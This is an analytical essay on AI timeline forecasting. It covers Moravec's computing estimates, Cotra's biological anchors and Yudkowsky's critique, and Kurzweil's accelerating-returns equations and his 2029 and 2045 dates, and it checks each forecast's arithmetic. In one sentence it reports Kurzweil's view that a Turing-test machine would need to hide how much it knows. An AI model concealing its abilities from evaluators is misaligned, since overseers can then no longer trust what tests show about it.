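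Moravec reported that computing power was doubling every year in the late 1990s and thought the pace might increase further. That rate implies a date of 2016, but he predicted that home computers would have the necessary power "before 2030", which fits a slower trend. The mismatch is clearer in the 1999 article, where Moravec wrote that a typical PC needed to become a million times more powerful, and that "at the present pace" this would take about 30 or 40 years. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the rate of one doubling a year that he gives in the same paragraph. His 30 or 40 years imply doubling times of 18 or 24 months. He may have been allowing for a slowdown out of caution, but he doesn't say so.

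Moravec expected the trend to last partly because earlier predictions of its end had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles explaining why progress was about to end. They worried about heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of the light used to print the circuits. The industry solved all of these problems and progressed faster, often using methods that had been in research laboratories for years. When similar articles appeared in 1996, Moravec pointed to new candidates, such as switches that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. This history is a fair reason to distrust announcements that the trend is over, but it is weaker evidence that the next set of laboratory devices will work.

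### His estimates from 1974 to 2004

Moravec had been making such forecasts since he was a student. In his 2004 account of how his expectations changed, he gives a different target and a different buyer for almost every decade.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second for a brain | Method | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits | A million linked chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
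| Late 1970s | No new figure | | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's date slipped mostly because he gave up on rich sponsors, and partly because his brain estimate rose a hundredfold. His 1974 plan assumed a project like the Apollo moon landings, but by the mid-1980s he no longer expected even one AI supercomputer. Between the last two rows, the target became ten times larger but the date hardly moved, because data from the 1990s showed computer prices falling faster than before.

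Moravec's former adviser, John McCarthy, had objected to the whole approach early on. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had set out to measure the processing power of nervous systems and computers. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He believed the computers of 1976 could already do it with better programs. On this view, the amount of computing that intelligence requires depends on how much programmers know.

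Moravec partly answered this in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from 2000, where he wrote that the belief in sufficient hardware "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to make sense of even a snippet. This is a good argument that the computers of 1976 were too slow for vision, but it doesn't show that 100 million MIPS would be enough for a computer to think.

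### Dates for hardware and dates for robots

In print, Moravec usually kept the two events apart. The hardware was due before 2030. The 1999 article gives the same date as *Robot* for human-level machines, 2040, and expects robots to surpass people "well before 2050". Moravec expected to get there through four generations of general-purpose robots:

- Robots with about 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard, by 2010. They would do simple chores but could not adapt when circumstances changed.
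- Robots with 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse, which would learn from built-in rewards and penalties.
- Robots with 5 million MIPS, like a monkey, which would rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world before trying them.
- Robots with 100 million MIPS, which would add abstract reasoning and match people.

Growth from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040 requires computing power to double only every 25 months, so the robot timetable could hold even if hardware progress slowed considerably. If the hardware arrived on time, engineers would have about ten years to write the software, though Moravec doesn't describe the gap that way.

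Moravec also said that his claim that computing power would eventually lead to human-level ability would be proved wrong if robots with enough power to match the whole brain still lacked particular animal or human skills. This is a proper test, but nobody could apply it before the hardware existed.

An earlier, smaller forecast allows a partial test. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make possible machines with reptile-like senses and movement. By his own figures, the computing power of robots rose on schedule, from about 1 MIPS in 1990 to nearly 1,000 in 1999. But in 1998 he wrote that robots had not yet reached the level of a lizard and would do so by 2010, and by 1999 he was rating 1,000 MIPS as equal to a guppy. He had claimed only that the hardware would make such robots possible, so the forecast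 was not a clear failure, but his date for reptile-level ability slipped by about ten years.

Moravec nevertheless has a reputation for predicting human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagines a 1988 conversation in which a character called Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, the writer gwern pointed out that the 1998 paper gives a date only for the hardware. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have changed his argument since 1988. Other readers quoted *Mind Children*, which says that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a humanlike computer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. One also found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

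Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer, and it was a good prediction. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, the target he had set in *Mind Children*. But he also made it easy to confuse this date with the arrival of intelligent machines. Elsewhere in that book he wrote that a thousandfold error in his estimate would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only 20 years, as if machines would be intelligent once they were fast enough. In his remark to Villa about "AI around 2020," he also treated the two dates as one.

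### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 AI researchers had worked for about half a century, and on Moravec's scale their robots had barely reached the level of insects. Many researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec replied that the field had "marked time" for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, a stagnation he called "the big freeze".

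Moravec blamed mainly money for AI researchers' lack of faster computers before about 1990. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of the same chapter on his university website, lists what AI groups could afford. In the mid-1960s, when American defence agencies were spending freely after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, a group might use a $10 million computer. By the 1970s it had a $1 million machine, by the early 1980s a $100,000 one, and by the late 1980s a $10,000 workstation. Budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so researchers got cheaper computers and more of them, but not faster ones. Around 1990 the price of a machine could hardly fall any further, and the power available to each program began to double every year.

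Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent the programmers their best machines for the publicity. In forty years chess programs went from beginner level to world champion level, while the number of moves they could explore rose ten-million-fold. When other fields got faster machines in the 1990s, they began to progress too. Moravec's examples include robots that drove across the country and Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that ran on about 115 MIPS.

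Some of Moravec's examples support his argument less than he thought. Sphinx II needed data as well as speed, because it learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which is as many as Moravec estimated the brain performs in a second and a half. A researcher could have run the same program at 1 MIPS in under five years, so slow hardware was an inconvenience but not the only obstacle.

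Hanson asked which computers Moravec had in mind. If progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the most powerful machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had not shown that this maximum power stayed the same for thirty years. Hanson thought some groups had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

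Moravec could answer from experience about the Connection Machine. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS because the processors spent so much time communicating. He would have been better off with two workstations like the one on his desk, which ran at 20 MIPS. As for firing researchers, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have put those sites only about seven years ahead, and that the political fallout would probably have cut the field's funding by 90%.

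Hanson pointed out that even after such a cut, the surviving researchers would have had faster machines, so by Moravec's logic progress should still have sped up. Moravec then built a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI requires 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20. If their employer instead keeps 125 of them and gives each eight times the computing, the hardware is ready in year 17. Ten researchers with $10 million machines have enough computing power in year 14, but they succeed then only if they can make all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in twenty years. Moravec did not believe they could, because discovery takes a lot of trial and error, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

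This weakens the claim that computing power sets the pace. The model gives a date for the hardware, but AI arrives on that date only if people have made enough discoveries by then, and the model has no equation for discoveries. Hanson asked for one, wanting to know how many trials were needed, what each would cost, and how the number of successful trials depended on researchers and on MIPS. He noted that without some penalty for using too many people at once, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

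Hanson also asked whether AI lacked speed or knowledge. Moravec thought McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach intelligence through copying conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he would admit that faster hardware might do little to help AI acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data-gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for this work, since a company selling robots can't leave the difficult parts to a human user.

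Duch made the related objection that speed was "just one necessary condition", alongside a suitable structure for the machine and ways of representing knowledge, space and time. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme of the 1980s that had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. The comparison is a good argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had already accepted, but not that it is sufficient. Elephants have larger brains than people do but lack human intelligence.

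### Biological anchors

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* revived Moravec's method on a much larger scale. Written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, it compared several ways of making the estimate, including scaling up from the retina. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough, given the right software. His range of plausible values ran well above and below that.

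Ajeya Cotra, his colleague, then tried to turn estimates of this kind into a date. Moravec had asked how much computing it takes to run a brain-like program, but Cotra asked how much it takes to train one, since modern AI systems are neural networks that acquire their abilities by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, over a huge number of examples. As Yudkowsky outlines her method, she estimated how many parameters a network would need to match a brain, how many examples it would take to train them, and how much computing that training would require. She then projected when falling prices and better algorithms would make the training affordable, assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given task every two or three years.

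She calls these comparisons "biological anchors". She gave most weight to networks of roughly brain size. She also considered the computing a person's brain does while growing up, which gives an early date, and all the computing evolution used to produce brains, which gives a late one. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors* (Scott Alexander, 2022) gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

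Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that Moravec ignored the computation needed for training. This was understandable in 1988, when nobody trained networks on anything near the modern scale. By 1998 Moravec had considered training. He expected factories to train robot software on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer, then copy the finished programs into every robot. But he did not include training in his predicted date, and a factor of a thousand is small compared with the figures Yudkowsky attributes to Cotra's report, in which a network running at 10¹⁶ operations a second goes through 10¹³ rounds of training.

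Yudkowsky thought that correcting Moravec in this way missed the real mistake. He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and AI arrives when the available computing is enough to meet the requirement. The brain is evidence of how much computing evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's. McCarthy had made much the same point in 1976.

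He illustrated this with electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought equal computing was no better a guide than equal power consumption, because machines and brains use both so differently. The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, because he had some evidence that chess programs and robots improved with more instructions per second, whereas no one had evidence that they improved with more watts. Still, matching the brain in one resource can't establish a date without some further reason to think that resource is what's missing.

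Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, offered such a reason in the comments. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, but human labour by only a few. He thought hardware accounted for more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit, so a forecaster should model it most carefully. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. She asked whether anyone believed that an old chess-style search program could match AlphaGo, the system that mastered the board game Go, just by running on a faster computer.

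Another commenter had relevant chess results. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used. Running the 1995 winner on modern hardware would cost far less than a thousandth as much as it did then, so hardware seems to have contributed more. But algorithms seem to have contributed more if the goal is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs stop improving long before they reach it, however fast the computer. Shulman and Kosoy can both find support in these results, and their dispute depends on whether better algorithms keep arriving at about the same time as the hardware they need.

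Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms in a similar way. If better algorithms halve the computing requirement every two or three years, then researchers with 2006 methods and about fifty times as much computing should have been able to match anything AI did in 2021. He found this absurd, since in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers. Cotra replied that her definition gives a good team a few years to work out how to use the extra computing, so it wouldn't be limited to 2006 programs. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more computing, but she wasn't sure how much more. Her reply answers his objection, but it also makes the assumption much harder to check.

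Yudkowsky also wrote objections to his own argument. His imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that in 1988 the same reasoning would have led him to call Moravec's estimate of the necessary computing too high, and so to expect AI before 2010. Yudkowsky says that he gives this some weight, and recalls owning a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". The imaginary Open Philanthropy also asks how Cotra's median can be both worthless as evidence and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He says that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing, and that he separately believes AI will come well before 2050, though he declines to give a year.

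He was also suspicious of how far away the predicted date was. Charles Platt, whom Vinge had quoted in 1993, is the source of a joke that AI is always thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it, and 2030 was also 32 years away when Moravec wrote in 1998. In August 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to about 2040, partly because she was now using a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI.

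## Why did Kurzweil settle on 2029 and 2045?

Like Moravec, Kurzweil started from the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation the brain does. He added a theory of why the price keeps falling, and he trusted it enough to predict dates for the software and the singularity as well as the hardware. He chose his date for human-level AI before he published his equations in 2001. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that his first book, written in the 1980s, had predicted that machines would match human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050. By 1999 he had narrowed this to 2029.

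### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, traces the feedback between stages to early life, when DNA provided a way to record designs that worked. Much later, evolution produced people, who produced technology. Computers show the same feedback on a smaller scale. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation. He concludes that the speed, cost-effectiveness and overall power of such a process grow exponentially. People also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which he thinks makes the growth rate itself rise.

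Kurzweil's long exponential is a chain of S-shaped curves, each starting as the last one flattens. In his account, each technology grows slowly, then explosively, then levels off as it nears its limits. In this last phase, researchers and investors look for a replacement, which has usually found a niche already. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them.

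In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counts five successive computing technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year after that. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

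A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each replacement technology arrives on time and improves on the last by a large enough factor. Suppose each technology raises performance a thousandfold over 15 years. If each successor is ready immediately, performance keeps doubling every 18 months. If there is a ten-year wait between technologies, the average doubling time rises to two and a half years. Kurzweil's theory explains why people look for a successor, but it doesn't show that they will find one by a given date. His evidence was four successful replacements, which is an encouraging but small sample.

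Kurzweil also considered the objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replied that technology draws on accumulated knowledge and on human ingenuity in changing markets, which don't run out as food and space do. Computing has physical limits, but he expected them to matter only in a couple of centuries. His reply answers the objection for ideas, but not for the money and factories needed to turn ideas into chips.

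Kurzweil applies the law to technical progress in general, claiming that its rate doubles every decade. From this he gets his best-known figure, that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at its closing rate: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800. This difference matters far less than the assumption that progress has a rate that doubles every decade. The only unit he offers for measuring progress is the time between major innovations.

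### The equations behind the law

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of computing. It has these quantities:

- *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given price.
- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *t* is time.
- *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants.

Kurzweil makes two assumptions. The power of computers is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of the computers available:

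*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

(He writes the second equation as an integral, which is equivalent if the world starts with some knowledge.) Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.69/(*c*₁*c*₂).

To explain why the doubling time had been falling, Kurzweil brings in *N*, the amount people spend on computing, which he assumes grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, so the second equation becomes:

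d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*NW*

The percentage growth rate is now *c*₁*c*₂*N* instead of *c*₁*c*₂. Whenever spending doubles, so does the growth rate. If *N* starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ × exp[(*c*₁*c*₂/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

where *W*₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. This is what Kurzweil calls a double exponential, because there is an exponential inside the exponent.

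The solution he printed is different. It simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of *t*², a curve on which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year and doesn't compound. The slip did him no good, since his own equations imply faster growth than his answer to them. It also had no effect on his dates, which come from a separate formula that he fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

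This one is a true double exponential. The table gives some of its values, with the doubling time at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 2059 | 1 × 10³¹ | 7 months |

The growth rate doubles about every 57 years, so both it and computing power are finite at every date. Kurzweil agrees that there is no mathematical singularity. He thinks growth will only look infinite to people whose minds haven't improved.

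Small changes to the model's assumption that power (*V*) is proportional to knowledge (*W*) give very different forecasts. Kurzweil calls the assumption conservative, because separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If knowledge initially grows at 7% a year and spending is constant, his assumption implies that knowledge increases a hundredfold in 66 years. If *V* is instead proportional to the square of *W*, growth is hyperbolic and knowledge becomes infinite after just over 14 years. If *V* is proportional to the square root of *W*, the hundredfold increase takes 257 years and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Exponential growth is the borderline between these last two cases, so Kurzweil has assumed the result more than derived it.

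The assumption about spending can't hold forever either. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) cites the computer industry's growth from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. Once computing takes up a large share of the world economy, spending on it can grow only as fast as the economy does, and the extra acceleration has to stop unless the economy accelerates too.

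### From the brain to 2029

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections, whereas Moravec had scaled up from the retina. In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate in 2016 or 2017 and Kurzweil's in 2023, a difference of only about seven years.

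The date depends on Kurzweil's assumption, built into the curve from 2000 onwards, that computers will do the simple calculations needed to imitate neural connections, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Without this assumption, the hardware would arrive about six years later. He also left out a possible reduction in the computing needed. He mentions Lloyd Watts's simulation of part of the human auditory system, and says that efficient simulations of this kind need about 1,000 times less computing than the neurons could theoretically perform. If the same were true of the whole brain, $1,000 would have bought enough computing by about 2014.

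Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, with researchers working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. In 2001 he described several ways to collect the data. Researchers could freeze a brain shortly before death and examine it one thin slice at a time, or improve the scanners that work from outside the skull. The best method, possible by about 2030, would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record every connection from close up.

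Kurzweil thought the task was manageable because the brain's initial design is fairly compact. A complete record of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome holds only about a billion. Kurzweil estimated that removing the genome's repetition would leave about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The rest of the information in an adult brain comes from repeated patterns and from experience. Researchers would therefore need to understand the patterns but would not have to copy every connection.

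In the Edge talk, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power in about twenty years. He thought it conservative to allow thirty years, or until 2031, for a complete map of the brain and models of every region. In the 2005 book he was a little more optimistic, expecting personal computers to have the hardware by about 2020 and researchers to have effective software models by the mid-2020s. A computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that judges questioning it by text could not tell it from a person. He therefore allowed about five years after the hardware for the software, and a few more to turn it into a working intelligence. *Big Think*'s *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* later quoted him as saying that the reverse-engineering of the brain would itself be complete by 2029.

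The software timetable is much less precise than the hardware one. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces it to Kurzweil's claims that brain-scan resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, and that working models followed close behind. AI Impacts points out that he never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with hardware. Researchers can infer little from a doubling of scan resolution about how many more doublings they need, or whether they will understand what they see. His trends make a date around 2030 plausible if understanding keeps up with data, but they give no reason to choose 2029 over 2025 or 2040.

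### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity uses a different calculation. He compares all the computing power that people will manufacture in a year with all the brains on Earth. As AI Impacts reconstructs it, the argument in the 2005 book goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then the world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. So each year's new machines will perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
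3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶. Each year, people will therefore manufacture as much computing power as the whole human race has in its heads.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars will buy 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He considered the early 2030s too soon, since machines that only doubled the world's thinking power would not be a profound enough change.

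The billion has no special significance. It is the world's annual spending on computers, a trillion dollars, divided by the price of one computer, a thousand dollars. AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and suggests that a billionfold excess makes more sense as an upper bound. If a hundredfold excess is enough, the same reasoning gives a date in the 2030s. A smaller flaw is that the calculation counts only the machines made in one year rather than all those in use, but this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

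The growth rate between steps 1 and 4 is more of a problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second between 2032 and 2045 requires 30 doublings, or one every five months, while the 2001 curve takes about 23 years to cover the same increase. Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s extends a thousand times higher, to 10²⁹ calculations per second for the year's production. Starting from the top of that range requires only 20 doublings, but they would still have to come every eight months.

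In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that he keeps extrapolating after machines take over the research. He says that the formula for accelerating progress already predicts machines that improve their own designs ever faster. Human thought would eventually be too slow to maintain the acceleration, but machines would allow it to continue. On this view, machine researchers keep progress on the curve rather than push it higher. But in the same chapter he imagines scientists who think a million times faster and make a century of progress in an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the trend continuing unchanged.

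### How the argument has changed

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), but his reasons for them appear to differ across his texts from 2001, 2005 and 2024.

| | 2001 essay and talk | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time for computing per dollar | About a year, and falling | About a year, and falling | About 16 months |
| Human-level AI | Within 30 years | By the end of the 2020s | By 2029 |
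| Singularity | Shortly before 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| What the singularity involves | Progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow | A year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence | People extend their minds many millions of times |

In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, which agrees with his figure of 16 months per doubling. But his 2001 curve predicted an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling below a year. By his own figures, the doubling time rose instead. He now describes the record since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

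At the slower rate of one doubling every 16 months, a billionfold increase takes 40 years. If machines match the human race in the early 2030s, they won't reach a billion times its power, and so meet the 2005 definition of the singularity, until the early 2070s. Higher spending would bring that date forward, but a tenfold increase would do so by only about four and a half years.

The new definition fits the slower rate better. Kurzweil now expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, giving the artificial part of a person's mind thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects the figure to be in the millions by 2045. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at the current rate, so growth from thousands in 2032 would reach millions in about 2045. He may not have worked it out this way, but he has kept the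 date while greatly reducing the computing it requires. He had earlier given *Futurism* an intermediate definition, reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, in which people would merge with AI and multiply their effective intelligence a billion times.

Kurzweil has been more consistent about what 2029 means. He still expects a machine to pass a strict Turing test by then, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He says the machine will have to hide how much it knows, because one that could instantly solve any mathematical problem would give itself away. So by the time AI passes the test, he expects it to be far better than the best people in most fields.

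### Does history accelerate?

Kurzweil has measurements of computer prices, but he also wants to show that his law covers evolution and technology as a whole, so he charts milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to happen. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

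Kurzweil expected critics to say he had picked events to suit his case, so he added fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They produced a thicker line with the same slope. He also reproduced a chart by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events on such lists into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil concluded that the acceleration did not depend on his selection of events.

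Modis did not accept this conclusion, although much of the evidence was his. He warned that the choice of events was subjective, and argued that natural growth doesn't stay exponential. An S-curve looks exponential in its first half, so a chart of past growth can't show that the growth will stay exponential. When Modis fitted an S-curve to his milestones, he found that complexity was growing at about its fastest rate and that its growth would soon start to slow. Kurzweil's general answer is that a new S-curve begins whenever an old one flattens. That has happened repeatedly in computing, but his answer is harder to apply to a chart that is supposed to include every technology already, because Modis's question is whether the total of all the S-curves will flatten too.

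Using many lists still leaves a selection problem if the people who wrote them share a point of view. The milestones on Modis's chart include the first hominoids, the first orangutan, and the split between chimpanzees and humans. These events are important in human ancestry, but someone studying the history of another group of animals would have chosen different ones. Several of the fifteen lists come from specialists in human origins, and two are by Modis himself.

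An even simpler reason to expect a straight line is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian starts 10 billion years ago and always picks a next milestone half as old as the last. The events are 10 billion years old, 5 billion, 2.5 billion and so on, and the gap after each is half its age. On Kurzweil's axes these points form a perfect straight line. Twenty-eight of them stretch from 10 billion to about 75 years ago, which is close to the range of Modis's 28 milestones. Kurzweil's own end points also fit the pattern. Life is about four billion years old, and the gap after it is two billion years. The personal computer was nearly thirty years old in 2005, and the gap after it is fourteen years.

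A historian in the year 1500 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection soon after the book came out, observing that the singularity is always near on such a chart. Taken literally, the line shows hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. If the gap between milestones is always half the time remaining until the present, the pace of change becomes infinite in the year the chart is drawn, so Kurzweil's chart puts the singularity in about 2005.

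The chart also conflicts with his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If that had been true throughout the twentieth century, milestones would have been about 1,000 times further apart in the 1880s than in the 1980s. The personal computer and the Web are fourteen years apart, so the telephone and the next milestone would have been about 14,000 years apart. Kurzweil does say that the doubling time used to be longer, which resolves the conflict, but then the chart doesn't support ten years as the present value.

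History still appears to have accelerated. Life consisted of single cells for a very long time, and the twentieth century produced much more new technology than the tenth. But the chart would look much the same whether the acceleration was strong or fairly weak.

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took several thousand important innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in the late nineteenth century and had fallen ever since. American patents per person peaked early in the twentieth century. Kurzweil dismissed the list of innovations as arbitrary and said it was no basis for measuring progress. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to his own milestones, which are far fewer.

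Huebner's figures are also less damaging to Kurzweil than they first appear. The world's population grew more than fourfold between the 1870s and 2005, so innovations per person could fall by three-quarters without the yearly total falling. Reference books may miss recent innovations, because it takes decades to learn which ones mattered. But if the data are even roughly right, each innovation now takes more people than it used to. This is hard to reconcile with a law in which every advance makes the next one easier.

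### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had paid for a large institute to study the brain. In 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity might happen one day, but that 2045 was far too early. They said faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI would also need much better software, and programmers could not write it without first understanding how human thought works.

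Allen and Greaves doubted that this understanding would grow exponentially. Scientists who study a natural system in more detail usually find that it is more complicated than they expected. They then need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories, so each advance is harder than the last. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They thought the brain was an especially bad case, because evolution had refined its individual structures for particular purposes over millions of years. They saw the same problem in AI research, where programs could do impressive things in a narrow area but failed outside it.

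Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the genome contains far too little information to specify every circuit in the brain separately, so the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times and fill in the remaining detail through experience. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", his term in the 2005 book for judging a whole field by its current difficulties and tools.

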